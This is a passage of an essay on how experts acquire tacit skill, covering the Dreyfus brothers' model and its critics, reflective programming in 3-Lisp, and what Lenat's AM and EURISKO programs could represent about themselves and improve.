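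Better-controlled experiments suggest the opposite. Gobet and Chassy cite Robbins and colleagues (1995), who tested large samples of players and found that they chose substantially worse moves when a second task occupied the central executive, the part of working memory that directs attention. The positions were tactical, which call for short, precise calculation, so the brothers could reply that Kaplan won through intuitive strategy. Gobet and Chassy think this unlikely, because nearly every game between masters has moments when tactics are crucial.

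Other results show that fast recognition is real. In one study that Gobet and Chassy describe, a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of chess problems within 10 seconds, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5%. In another, results in fast chess accounted for 81% of the variation in players' ordinary ratings. This means that the best players at fast chess also tend to be the best at slow chess, which could be true even if everyone played much better with more time. They also report that less thinking time lowers the standard of play, although grandmasters still play at a fairly high level.

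Even a flawless version of the Kaplan experiment would show only that experts can play well without conscious analysis. Kaplan might still have been following unconscious rules while he added numbers.

### Could the rules be unconscious?

In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, the brothers admit that the idea that experts follow unconscious rules is "not provably mistaken", but they find it implausible for several reasons. Experts act with great speed and ease. Even the most complicated expert systems had failed to reach expert level in fields where people could check the quality of the results. Artificial neural networks could behave with some intelligence although nobody could interpret their computations as applying a theory.

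None of these reasons proves that experts do not follow rules. Speed is evidence against slow, step-by-step reasoning, but the brain might match many rules at once. Expert systems may have failed because they had too few rules rather than the wrong kind of knowledge. Neural networks show that a system can have a skill without rules for it, but human brains may work differently.

Stuart Dreyfus later drew on neuroscience in *System 0* to argue that skill depends on procedural memory, which is separate from the memory for facts and events that people can report. Patients with amnesia learned to read mirror-reversed text even though they could not remember the training. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which affects the procedural system, lost skills but kept their memory for facts. When people spent 15 weeks learning a simplified form of Japanese chess, brain scans showed increasing activity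 in areas associated with procedural memory.

This is good evidence that skill need not draw on facts a person could report, but much weaker evidence about the form in which the brain stores the skill. Procedural memory might itself contain something like condition-action pairs, and knowing which brain areas are active does not rule this out.

### Stored patterns as a rival explanation

William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed in 1973 that chess intuition is the recognition of stored patterns. On this theory, players learn many patterns of pieces, each linked to possible actions. For example, a certain arrangement of pawns in front of the king might call to mind an attack that sacrifices a bishop. The player thinks of the move at once, without conscious reasoning. Chase and Simon's evidence included masters' ability to recall a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds. Each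 link between a pattern and an action is a production rule, and researchers have used programs made of such rules to simulate how novices become experts at solving physics problems.

The brothers objected that a chess position contains many patterns, which may suggest different moves, and that the theory did not explain how a player chooses among those moves. The theory also defined each pattern separately from the rest of the board, whereas they believed that an expert responds to the whole position. In *System 0*, Stuart Dreyfus adds that Chase and Simon studied how players reconstruct positions, not how they choose moves. The suggestion that the same patterns explain play took up only a short passage in a 65-page paper.

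The objection about method is fair, since remembering a position is a different task from playing it. The problem of choosing among moves does not seem fatal to the theory, because every production system needs some way to choose when several rules match. The garage program, for example, uses the order of its rules. But a good way of choosing would be a large part of a chess player's skill, so the theory has to explain it.

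Stuart Dreyfus notes that the 1986 edition of *Mind over Machine* offered an explanation of expertise similar to Simon's, except that he and his brother Hubert insisted that experts recognize a similar situation as a whole. By the 1988 edition, the brothers had learned that a neural network could link whole situations to responses, and they replaced the term "pattern recognition" with "discrimination and association".

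Even if Simon was right, interviews would not capture much of a master's skill. *From Socrates to Expert Systems* cites an estimate that a master can distinguish about 50,000 types of position. At five minutes for each type and its best response, describing them all would take more than 500 eight-hour days. The two theories differ more about a program that acquires such a skill by itself. If the skill consists of patterns linked to actions, the program could store each link as a separate structure, which its metalevel could find and edit. If the brothers are right that a skill has no such parts, inspecting the program's inner workings would reveal only a mass of connections.

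### Thinking during expert performance

Other critics argue that experts think far more than the Dreyfus brothers claim. Montero (2019), in *Chess and the conscious mind*, uses experimental results to argue that chess players consciously think and deliberate even when each has only one minute for all their moves. If she is right, fast play alone does not show that a player has stopped thinking.

Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in their *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, say that critics have overlooked a condition in *Mind over Machine*, which claimed that experts do not solve problems or make decisions "when things are proceeding normally". A chess master who is unsure may look several moves ahead and then judge the resulting positions by intuition.

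Gobet (2018), in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, finds this inconsistent. He quotes the book as saying that experts do not need to calculate when they deliberate, although another passage describes them calculating. He also cites the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked strong players to think aloud as they chose a move. All of them searched through possible moves, even in a position so ordinary that several said it resembled ones they knew.

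De Groot's players may have thought about their choices more than they would in a game because he had them talk through each one. But Dreyfus and Rousse's defence, that experts don't think this way in normal situations, can't be tested unless they can say in advance which situations are normal. Otherwise, they can treat any sign of thinking as proof that the situation wasn't normal.

Rousse and Dreyfus later explained more fully when experts deliberate. If a situation is so new that no perspective comes to mind, experts calculate from rules, as learners do. If one does, they may test it against alternatives. The philosophers Wayne Christensen and John Sutton and the psychologist Doris McIlwain argue that experts use conscious thought to control the strategic side of a performance. Rousse and Dreyfus reply that experts can change strategy without thinking. Once an outfielder sees that he cannot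 reach a ball, the wall and the runners on base suddenly matter to him, and he changes what he is doing. This is plausible for familiar plays, but the example does not show how often experts change strategy this way.

A person can think consciously without following rules. A chess player may deliberately imagine a move and then feel that the resulting position is bad, without being able to say why. Montero's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that experts normally do not think than against the claim that they do not follow rules.

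### How experts improve

In 2005, Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that experts deliberate when they have time, to improve their intuition rather than replace it. In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, they explain that experts do this by asking whether the goal that seems obvious is the right one, not by reviewing rules for choosing a goal. The danger is tunnel vision, in which a person's early interpretation of a situation affects how they interpret everything that follows. To guard against it, experts try to see the situation differently or consult people who might.

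The brothers think most improvement comes from experience and the feelings that go with it. They imagine a driver who overtakes dangerously and avoids an accident only because another driver reacts quickly. If he responds by revising a rule, perhaps deciding that he will never hurry or that he will pass only when it is exceedingly safe, they think he will remain merely competent. If he instead feels the full force of the fright without asking what went wrong or why, they think he will be less likely to overtake in similar situations and will have a better chance of becoming an expert.

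For support, Stuart Dreyfus cites Patricia Benner's research on nurses, which found that trainees who did not stay emotionally involved in their work stopped developing. Benner relied on interviews and observation, so it is hard to tell whether involvement made the nurses better or the better nurses found it easier to stay involved. It is also hard to believe that analysing mistakes generally holds people back. The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that top performers improve through deliberate practice, structured work on particular weaknesses with feedback. Rousse and Scapini (2026) reply in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* that the Dreyfus model allows for this, because experts who want to go on learning return to effortful practice.

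Rousse and Dreyfus describe something similar at the stage of mastery. In training, an aspiring master deliberately tries an unfamiliar perspective and accepts that performance may get worse for a while. If the experiment succeeds, the new response eventually comes without effort. Their example is the high jumper Dick Fosbury, who realized that deep foam mats let him land on his shoulders and back, and won Olympic gold in 1968 with the new technique. On this account, people deliberate about what to try, and the results change the skill without anyone having to describe it.

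### What the brothers thought of learning machines

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, a program adjusts the connections until the network gives the desired outputs for a set of examples, so the network's designer does not need a theory of the skill. This fit the Dreyfus brothers' view that experts do not follow rules, but in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* they doubted that networks would generalize as people do.

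Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus used a story they called a legend to show how a neural network can learn the wrong thing from its examples. The army trained a network to tell photographs of woods with partly hidden tanks from photographs of woods without them. It did well on the original photographs but failed completely on new ones. The original photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Two networks can agree on every training example and still respond differently to new cases. The brothers suggested giving a network something like a beginner's conceptual understanding before it learned from experience. They thought networks might then become expert in isolated fields such as chess, but they saw no grounds for optimism about general artificial intelligence in the following century.

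Hubert Dreyfus was harsher in the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). Gobet and Chassy quote him as saying that the revived interest in neural networks was "merely getting its deserved chance to fail". They report that he also concluded that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, faced serious practical and theoretical problems.

Stuart Dreyfus came to see reinforcement learning as a partial explanation of human skill. *System 0* describes temporal difference learning, a method for working out which of many decisions led to a good or bad result. Suppose a backgammon program estimates its chance of winning at 60%. After its move and the opponent's reply, the estimate rises to 70%. The rise suggests that the earlier estimate was too low, so the program raises that estimate slightly and becomes a little more likely to make the same move again. It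 can therefore learn from every move before the game ends. In the early 1990s, the program TD-Gammon used this method to learn backgammon by playing against itself, and according to Dreyfus it came to play as well as the world's best players.

Neuroscientists later found that the brain chemical dopamine appears to act as a similar reward signal. But Dreyfus points out that the method applies only to decisions within a fixed perspective. As far as he knew in 2014, nobody had explained in detail how perspectives interact with this kind of learning in the brain.

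The brothers doubted that neural networks could generalize very far, but recent systems count against their pessimism. Rousse and Scapini list current systems that predict protein structures, draft legal documents and write software on a massive scale. These systems learned from data rather than from rules dictated by experts, so their success also fits the brothers' view that a skill need not come from stated rules.

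### The model and generative AI

Rousse and Scapini apply the skill model to people who use generative AI. These users can now produce expert-level work without going through the stages that used to lead to it, and they often have to supervise work they could not do themselves. Rousse and Scapini call the ability to direct an AI system, judge its output and take responsibility for the result "orchestration expertise". They describe three stages in acquiring it: recognizing that familiar intuitions no longer suffice, learning when to rely on the system, and rethinking the work itself.

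Their main example is Maya, an accountant with fifteen years' experience at a restaurant chain. Her employer gave her three months to build a revenue analysis system in Power BI, a data program she had never used. The code she first pasted in from ChatGPT did not work. She made progress when she began asking ChatGPT to teach her the steps, and checked its results against her own spreadsheets and the company's accounts. She caught errors this way, such as figures for a whole fiscal year when she had asked for particular days.

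Maya is one anonymized case from the authors' consulting work. The check she describes is also explicit, since she compared two sets of figures. A less experienced colleague with the same spreadsheets might have caught the error too. The case is therefore better evidence for the value of having something reliable to check against than for that of intuition.

Rousse and Scapini also worry about where future experts will come from. They cite research finding that generative AI has reduced employment most steeply at the entry level, although economists still disagree about the explanation. If expert judgment comes from dealing with many real cases, as the Dreyfus model implies, employers cannot make up for the lost jobs by giving newcomers a better manual. They propose apprenticeships in which novices compare AI output with known examples, practise diagnosing its failures, and hear from experienced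 colleagues why a particular result is good or bad. They have not tested whether people trained this way develop the same judgment.

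## What a reflective program can change in itself

If experts learn much of their skill from cases, a program built from their statements starts with only part of that skill. Whether the program can improve depends on what it can change in itself. Premise 2 of the argument is that a reflective program can change only what its self-representation names. The idea behind it comes from work on programming languages in the 1980s.

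### From representing the world to representing oneself

In his 1982 MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, Smith set out the standard that Rapaport quotes and called it the "knowledge representation hypothesis". By this standard, a machine's statements of what it knows must also help cause its behaviour. An inner process works on these statements, reacting only to their form. For example, the Lisp interpreter returns 5 when it receives (+ 2 3), although nothing in it connects the symbol 2 with the number two.

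Smith distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. The strong version is that anything that knows must work this way, and the weak version is that somebody could build a machine that does. He saw no reason to accept the strong version and was also sceptical of the weak one. He worked within the hypothesis because most AI researchers had adopted it and he wanted to clarify what it involved.

Many of those researchers also held what Smith called the "reflection hypothesis", which says that if a program can reason about the world by manipulating representations of it, the program can reason about itself by manipulating representations of its own operations and structures. Somebody has to provide these extra representations, because even a program made entirely of representations may have no access to the ones it is made of.

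The extra representations also have to affect how the program runs. Maes uses the term "causal connection" for the two-way link that makes a program reflective. This link guarantees that the self-representation is always accurate about the aspects of the program it covers, and that the program always behaves as described in those aspects.

Smith illustrates the two directions with a canoeist who falls into a river and later works out that he should lean downstream when leaving an eddy. He has to remember what he was doing just before he capsized to reach this conclusion, and the conclusion is useful only if it changes how he paddles next time. A general-purpose computer can simulate itself, but this is not reflection, because editing the simulation would not change the computer.

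The canoeist may need practice before the advice changes his paddling, and it may never change it. In a reflective language, the interpreter guarantees that when a program changes its description of itself, its behavior changes to match, for anything the program can describe.

### 3-Lisp

Smith built the language 3-Lisp to show how a running program could have this kind of connection to itself. It belongs to the Lisp family, in which programs have the same form as data, so one program can build another or take it apart.

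While a Lisp interpreter runs a program, it keeps track of an environment and a continuation. The environment is the list of variables and their current values. The continuation is what the interpreter will do with the result of the current step. For example, while the interpreter is adding 1 and 2 in (/ 36 (+ 1 2)), the continuation is to divide 36 by the result.

Most languages keep a program's environment and continuation out of its reach. A 3-Lisp program can call a "reflective procedure", which receives the environment, the continuation and the piece of program that the interpreter was working on. The procedure can inspect and alter them before the ordinary program resumes.

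Maes gives a small example in this style, a function that looks up a variable in the environment and passes its value to the continuation. If the variable has no value, the function first sets it to 1. Suppose a program sets *x* to 36 and divides it by the value the function returns for *y*. If *y* is 12, the answer is 3. If *y* has no value, an ordinary program would stop with an error, but this one sets *y* to 1 and gives 36.

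A program can also change what happens next. The *3-LISP Reference Manual* (Smith and des Rivières, 1983) mentions a procedure called QUIT, which discards its continuation, so the interpreter never carries out the remaining steps.

A reflective procedure is a program, so an interpreter has to run it, and Smith wanted programs to inspect that interpreter too. 3-Lisp therefore behaves as if an interpreter written in 3-Lisp ran each program, a second one ran the first, and so on without end. No computer can run infinitely many interpreters. *3-lisp*, a web page about the language, explains that the implementation creates a level only when a program calls a reflective procedure, and then constructs the state that the interpreter at that level would have been in.

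### Three descriptions of one interpreter

3-Lisp programs can inspect environments and continuations because Smith chose to describe the interpreter in those terms. He points out that other theories of Lisp are possible, including some without environments. A reflective language based on one of those would probably give its programs different things to inspect. Maes works out the consequences of Smith's idea of theory relativity using three descriptions of the same Lisp interpreter, each of them a Lisp program.

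The first description has only one step, which is to evaluate an expression in a given environment with a given continuation. It lets a program refer only to the expression, the environment, the continuation and the interpreter as a whole. The program can add a step before or after the evaluation, but it cannot refer to anything that happens during the evaluation.

The second description sets out what the interpreter does with each kind of expression. A number evaluates to itself, and a variable evaluates to its value in the environment. For a built-in operation such as addition, the interpreter evaluates the arguments, then applies the operation. For a programmer-defined function, it builds a new environment and evaluates the function's definition there. A procedure named lexical-make-env builds the new environment.

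Suppose the garage program has a function called *cost*, which multiplies its argument, *hours*, by a variable called *rate*. Another function sets *rate* to 60 and then calls *cost* with *hours* equal to 2. In Maes's original interpreter, the new environment created for the call contains only the function's own arguments, so *rate* has no value inside *cost* and the calculation fails.

With the second description, a program can replace lexical-make-env with a procedure called dynamic-make-env, which adds the function's arguments to the environment of whatever called it. Now *cost* finds that *rate* is 60 and returns 120. The two procedures differ only in how they finish. When there are no more arguments to add, the first ends the new environment there, and the second attaches the caller's environment. Programmers call the two ways of looking up variables lexical and dynamic scoping. (Full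 lexical scoping also lets a function use variables from the place in the program where its definition stands, which Maes's simplified version omits.)

The program cannot make this change with the first description, which represents evaluation as a single step and has no name for the procedure that builds the new environment, so there is nothing to replace. The program might still get 120 by rewriting *cost* and every call to it to make the rate a second argument, but it would have to do the same for every other function that relied on a caller's variable. The garage program had the same problem when it could not change the order of its rules and needed a separate patch for each expensive repair.

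The second description also leaves out the continuation, which the first one includes. When the interpreter adds 1 and 2 in the middle of a division, the division comes next only because one evaluation has called another and resumes when it gets the result. A program with this description cannot refer to what comes next, so it could not define a procedure like QUIT.

The third description presents the interpreter in terms of the machine's registers, which are small stores that hold one item each, and instructions that save and restore their contents or jump to another part of the code. It is suited to analysing and changing how much time and memory the interpreter uses. However, it leaves implicit the recursion that is plain in the second description, where the interpreter evaluates an expression by evaluating its parts in the same way.

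| Description | What it names | A change it allows | What it leaves implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The interpreter as a whole, the expression, the environment and the continuation | Adding a step before or after evaluation | How evaluation works |
| Second | The treatment of each kind of expression | Switching to dynamic scoping | The continuation |
| Third | Registers, saved contents and jumps | Reducing the use of time or memory | The recursion |

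All three descriptions are correct, but the longest omits some of what the other two include. Adding detail to a self-description therefore does not always let a program change more of itself. Likewise, people with full access to MYCIN's rules could not directly change its diagnostic strategy, because no term in the rules stood for it.

### Why a self-description is never complete

Maes gives two reasons why a system's self-representation is always limited. One is that no representation contains complete information about what it represents. The other is that a system can modify itself only so far and still run, so it must have a kernel that nobody can make explicit and modifiable.

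If the garage program could edit the loop that selects its rules, a faulty edit could stop the loop from selecting anything. Even if the program had a rule for repairing the loop, it could no longer select that rule.

3-Lisp does not avoid this problem, even though every interpreter in its tower is a program that the level above can inspect. Maes explains that a language of this kind needs a second interpreter, written in another language, to run the tower. Smith wrote his in MacLisp, an existing Lisp dialect, and a 3-Lisp program cannot change that interpreter by reflecting.

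According to Smith, when a program reflects, it can inspect its environment, which had been part of the background, but the program that inspects it relies on a new background of its own. He compares this with two people who interrupt a conversation to settle the meaning of a word and have to use other words to do it.

The kernel can be quite small, so it was probably not the main limit on the symbolic programs of the 1980s. Incomplete representations mattered more, because designers had to choose what to describe and could describe only what they had noticed. NEOMYCIN later showed that no kernel had prevented MYCIN's designers from representing its diagnostic strategy.

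The form of the self-representation matters too. Maes uses the term "procedural reflection" for designs like 3-Lisp's, in which the self-representation is the program that runs the system. It stays accurate automatically because the interpreter runs the same structure that it makes available for inspection. But that structure has to be both efficient to run and easy to reason about, and these requirements often conflict.

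In "declarative reflection", the self-representation consists of statements about the system, such as a limit on how long its reasoning may take, and the interpreter must find a way to comply with them. If the garage program contained the statement "give advice within five seconds", its interpreter would have to work out which rules to skip. Maes cites two attempts at this kind of design but considers it an open question how far such a system can be built. She regards the difference between the two kinds of reflection as a matter of degree.

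Declarative reflection seems better suited to the principles behind a skill. "Try cheap repairs first" states how the program should behave, and it could stay the same while the rules changed. But someone would still have to think of the principle and write it down, and the interpreter would need enough competence of its own to apply it.

### Changes that bypass the description

Premise 2 holds for changes that a program makes by reasoning over its self-representation. The premise rules out fewer changes when the designers describe more of the program in that representation. Some designers described a good deal. For example, Douglas Lenat's discovery program EURISKO could edit some of its own control code.

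A program can also change without consulting a description of itself. Suppose the garage's interpreter keeps a score for each rule, starting at zero. After each case, it adds one to the score of every rule it used if the advice was right, and subtracts one if the advice was wrong. It uses the matching rule with the highest score, and breaks ties by choosing the one nearest the top of the list. No part of the program reasons about the scores.

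If Rule 3 is wrongly at the top, the program advises the first driver with a flat battery to replace the starter motor, and Rule 3's score falls to −1. For the next such driver, the interpreter uses Rule 1 and then Rule 2, and gives the right advice. The program has improved, although its self-representation need not mention the scores or the order of the rules. Soar, a real program, changes in this way when it adds rules to a memory that it cannot inspect.

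Rules 1 and 2 now each have a score of 1. If the next three drivers all have worn starter motors, only Rule 3 matches their reports, and its score rises from −1 to 2. The driver after that has a flat battery and gets the wrong advice again. The scores reflect how often each rule has led to good advice, which is not the mechanic's reason for putting Rule 3 last. A better scoring method could avoid this particular mistake, but somebody would have to design it.

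Maes argues that a program that learns still needs reflection. Its time and memory are limited and its knowledge is imperfect, and she thinks it can cope with these limits only by reasoning about them explicitly. For example, a program that can represent how long it has left can choose a quicker method. But the scoring program improved, at least for a while, without any such reasoning. Her argument is therefore more convincing as a case that reflection helps than as a case that improvement requires it.

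Premise 2 of the argument about tacit skill should be narrowed to say that a reflective program can change *by reasoning about itself* only the parts of itself that it represents. The conclusion then becomes that symbolic programs could improve only the articulated part of their competence by reasoning about it. Whether they could improve the rest by another method is a separate question.

### Access to text and knowledge of function

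A program in any general-purpose language can obtain its own complete text, and so include every line of its code in its self-representation, even if the language has no reflective facilities. This follows from the recursion theorem, which the mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938.

Let *f* be any computable procedure that takes the text of a program and some input *x*. The theorem states that there is a program *e* which, when it runs on *x*, gives the result *f*(*e*, *x*). In other words, *e* applies *f* to its own text. The proof shows how to build it:

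1. Write a program Q that takes a text *p* and an input *x*. Q first constructs the text of a new program, which is *p* with *p* itself already filled in as its first input. Then Q applies *f* to that new text and *x*.
2. Let *q* be the text of Q.
3. Let *e* be the program Q with *q* already filled in as its first input.
4. Running *e* on *x* is the same as running Q on *q* and *x*. Q constructs the text of *q* with *q* filled in, which is the text of *e*, and then computes *f*(*e*, *x*).

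The procedure *f* might count the characters in the text, or it might change one instruction, save the result as a new program and start it. A program could replace any line of itself this way, including lines that its official self-representation leaves out. This is not reflection in Maes's sense, because editing the copy does not alter the running program. The text also leaves out the machine that will run it, so there is still a kernel.

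The theorem gives a program access to its own text but no knowledge of function, meaning a representation of what a piece of code contributes to performance and why. The garage program could read in its code that Rule 3 comes third, but not why it does. Theory relativity applies here too, because program text describes the program in terms of instructions and may have no term for the principle behind them.

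Smith and des Rivières acknowledge that a reflective procedure in 3-Lisp can identify a program's general method only by sifting through countless unimportant details of spelling and syntax. The procedure also receives no account of the program's goal when reflection began. They thought the same design would work with a better kind of description, but that finding one was among the hardest outstanding problems in computer science and AI.

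Smith had the same difficulty with a program he had written himself. He had a working version of 3-Lisp within a few weeks, then spent most of a year explaining in English why it was the way it was, which he estimated took about ten times as much work as the programming. The language had relied from the start on a theory of what its symbols stood for, but that theory was tacit at first. Smith could read every line of the code, so lack of access was not the problem. This is one programmer's recollection, but MYCIN's rule writers had similar trouble recovering their own strategy.

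Part of the difficulty is that what code is good for depends on things outside the program. In the 2026 book *Computational Reflections*, Smith imagines a program that is supposed to list prime numbers and prints "38". Nobody can tell from the two characters alone that this is a mistake. In base ten they stand for thirty-eight, which is not prime, but in base eleven they stand for forty-one, which is. Likewise, the order of the garage's rules is good only because a starter motor costs more than charging a battery. If the prices were reversed, the same code could give drivers poor advice.

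According to Maes, Smith had concluded by 1986 that a system should count as reflective only if it could represent itself in relation to the world, including, for example, whether its data accurately described their subject. He now used "introspection" for what Maes called reflection, and she notes that nobody had yet built a system that met his new definition. In *Computational Reflections*, Smith judges that 3-Lisp failed because it was unusable in practice and programmers could not understand it. He blames the underlying theory of computation for lacking an adequate account of how programs relate to the things they are about. The basic idea still spread, and most programming languages now have at least rudimentary reflective facilities.

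A program that can change its own text can still improve without knowing the text's function, as long as it can test the results. The garage program could try all six orders of its three rules on past cases. But 20 rules have about 2.4 quintillion orders, and testing a million of them every second would take about 77,000 years. The program could save time by swapping two rules at a time and keeping each swap that helped, but it might get stuck at an order that no single swap improves. If it represented the principle behind the order and knew what each repair cost, it could sort the rules at once. A program with neither the principle nor any past cases could rewrite every line of its code, but it couldn't tell whether the new version gave better advice.

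## AM and EURISKO: what they stated about themselves and what they could improve

Douglas Lenat's programs AM and EURISKO could test many of the changes they made, and EURISKO could also read and edit much of its own machinery. His work on them grew partly out of the difficulty of getting knowledge from experts. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1980) expected experts to have particular trouble stating their heuristics, which are rules of thumb that suggest promising things to try or warn against unpromising ones. One solution was to have a program discover heuristics without an expert.

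### How AM formed new concepts

AM, the subject of Lenat's 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford, started with 243 heuristics and about 100 concepts from elementary set theory, such as sets, lists and union. Each concept had about 20 slots, labelled places for information such as its examples and generalizations. AM repeatedly chose a slot and tried to fill it in. It kept an agenda of these tasks, with reasons for doing each, and worked on the ones with the best reasons first.

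One heuristic was to take any operation on two things of the same kind and look at what happens when the two are identical. This turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. Another was to look for things that an operation turns into something extreme. For the operation that lists a number's divisors, a very short list is extreme, and the numbers with exactly two divisors are the primes.

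AM's longest run took a couple of hours. It defined several hundred concepts, about half of them reasonable. It reached the natural numbers, arithmetic, and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, before its progress began to slow in more advanced number theory.

The definition of each concept was a piece of Lisp code that tested whether something was an example of it. Lenat, in *EURISKO*, gives the definition of a set of sets, which checks that *s* is a set and that every element of *s* is a set. Slightly simplified, it reads:

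`(AND (Set s) (EVERY s Set))`

To generalize this concept, AM could substitute List for Set:

`(AND (List s) (EVERY s List))`

AM assumed that the new code defined some concept, in this case lists of lists, without first working out what the code would mean. It might later look for examples of the concept and conjectures about it.

### Why did AM work?

Lenat first credited AM's success to its heuristics, and thought the program had stalled because it had none for the new fields it reached. So in 1976 he began trying to make the heuristics modify one another, as they had modified mathematical concepts. He writes that the results were terrible "time after time".

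By 1983 Lenat had a different explanation, that AM had really been exploring short Lisp programs. Lisp draws heavily on mathematics, so many useful mathematical ideas can be defined in only a line or two of Lisp, and a small change to one of these definitions often produces another useful idea. As AM built on its own results, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same kinds of change succeeded less often. Lenat thought this made AM's success look much more like a fluke.

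If Lenat was right, AM owed much of its competence to the match between Lisp and mathematics, which nothing in AM represented. No heuristic stated that small changes to short definitions tend to be productive, or that they become less so as definitions grow. AM also had no way to discover this, since it did not study its own performance. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1986) contrasts it with EURISKO, which did. Lenat himself could read every line of AM long before he understood how its representation contributed to its competence, and he did not consider changing the representation until 1979.

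Kenneth Haase, who reimplemented EURISKO at MIT, calls this explanation correct but incomplete. He calculates that multiplication was only one step from AM's starting definitions and finding divisors only five, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. He thinks AM's ability to build on its own concepts was at least as important, because it used them to decide where to search next. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) also describes how AM arrived at numbers. AM had relaxed its test for whether two lists are equal into a test for whether they are the same length. A heuristic called CANONIZE then looked for a way to convert lists so that any two of the same length became equal. Replacing every element with the symbol T does this, since (A B C) and (X Y Z) both become (T T T). Lenat named the resulting lists "Numbers", and Haase argues that this gave them some of their meaning.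 CANONIZE worked only this once, because it could not handle the kind of concept it had just produced.

In *Lenat's AM program* (1987), the computer scientist Tom Dietterich rejects Lenat's explanation. He says that AM very rarely altered definitions in this way, and suspects that its methods of combining concepts would have produced plenty of interesting mathematics in any language. He cites a program by Weimin Shen that rediscovered addition, multiplication, logarithms and other operations without changing the code that defined its starting concepts. His main complaint is that, more than ten years after AM, nobody had properly tested any of the explanations. By then Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum had offered a third explanation: such programs lacked the enormous stock of everyday knowledge that people share. People who could study the program in detail still could not agree on what its competence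 consisted of.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used the program as an example of a wider problem in artificial intelligence, in which researchers build large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. The paper's introduction, which appears in a 1990 volume under the name of Partridge (1990), in *AM*, warns that the written theory may not match the program in detail. In a draft reply that survives in SAILDART (1982), an archive that holds his Stanford files, Lenat strongly agrees with the moral and wishes they had chosen somebody else's program. He concedes that the code sometimes lumped together several heuristics he had listed separately, so the 243 heuristics were really about 150 pieces, some of them very big. But he insists that he had described the control structure accurately, and that the passages they found obscure, about how AM wrote and tested tiny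 Lisp programs, were "at the heart of why and how AM worked".

Lenat and John Seely Brown published their answer directly after Ritchie and Hanna's paper in the same issue of the journal. They attributed the success of AM and EURISKO to a close connection between the form of the programs' representations and their meaning. This explanation also supports the criticism, because the thesis had credited AM's success to the heuristics.

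For decades outsiders could not check much of this because Lenat said he had kept no copy of either program. White_Flame (2023) describes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* finding both in SAILDART in November 2023, after Lenat's death. Another programmer has since made EURISKO run again with almost no changes.

### Heuristics that other heuristics could edit

In Lenat's failed early attempts, each heuristic had an IF slot and a THEN slot, and many of these held more than a page of Lisp. He looked for code that many heuristics had in common and gave it a slot of its own. For example, many heuristics ended by printing a message, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing instructions there. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small edits began to yield a high proportion of useful heuristics. Lenat himself had found the principle and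 used it to build into EURISKO's language the match between code and subject that AM had by luck.

EURISKO stored heuristics as well as ordinary concepts in records of this kind, called "units". A log in SAILDART (1981) shows it working on a heuristic called H1 on the evening of 29 March 1981. In plain English, the main slots of H1 were as follows.

| Slot | Contents |
|---|---|
| Abbrev | Specialize a sometimes-useful action |
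| IfPotentiallyRelevant | The action has some recorded applications |
| IfTrulyRelevant | Some of its results have high worth, but fewer than a fifth do |
| ThenConjecture | Record the conjecture that more specialized versions may be more useful |
| ThenAddToAgenda | Add a task to find such versions |
| ThenPrintToUser | Print an explanation |

A heuristic is an action, so H1 could apply to itself. Its record met both conditions, and EURISKO added a task to find more specialized versions of it. The program chose some slots at random and others for their high worth, and changed one term in each. In ThenAddToAgenda, it replaced "Specializations" with "SubSlots", so the new version would add a task to find an action's subslots instead of its specializations. In the slot that printed the explanation, it changed a number from 13 to 5. EURISKO made five new versions of H1 and then searched for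 applications of each, but the log lists none. Later it tried to generalize another heuristic by repeating and shuffling the words of that heuristic's English summary. The result began "Plan new Plan concepts concepts about gather", and EURISKO discarded it as a duplicate.

One evening's log cannot show how often such edits succeeded. Lenat describes another that failed. EURISKO replaced AND with OR in the IfPotentiallyRelevant slot of heuristic H12, which holds the first test of whether the heuristic applies. The new version passed this test much more often, but it passed the second no more often and saved no noticeable time. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one that forbade replacing AND with OR in an If slot. Most of these were probably too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each one only some of the time and recorded how well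 each one did. The rule about AND and OR survived, as did a variant of one other.

According to Lenat, slots helped EURISKO because they showed what each piece of code was for. For example, code in a slot called ThenDefineNewConcepts always created new units, had a standard format and took about 10 seconds per unit. With this information, he writes, EURISKO could almost always make meaningful changes, whereas changes to a large block of unlabelled code almost never worked.

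They gave only general knowledge, however. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) shows that an editor of rules may also need to know the reason behind each rule. In its example, a program for cleaning up chemical spills has three rules, which recommend lime for sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. When the lime runs out, somebody suggests replacing "lime" with "lye" throughout. This works for acetic and hydrochloric acid, where lime only neutralizes the acid. With sulphuric acid, lime must also form an insoluble compound, which lye does not do. The three rules look alike, so a program could make the right replacements only if each rule included the reason for using lime.

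### What EURISKO improved

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends up to a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules filled more than 100 pages, and the design of the fleets usually decided the battle. Lenat added 146 units by hand to describe the game, and gave EURISKO a sensible first fleet of 20 large ships. The program altered the fleet and simulated battles between versions. Each battle took 2 to 30 minutes. Afterwards, the program looked for differences between the two fleets and proposed rules that would have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If several rules remained, it designed new fleets that followed one and broke the others.

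The 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents had about 20 ships, each with one huge weapon. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the opponent lost 5. After the fourth exchange, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the opponent had 1. The program also found loopholes. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew's size to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

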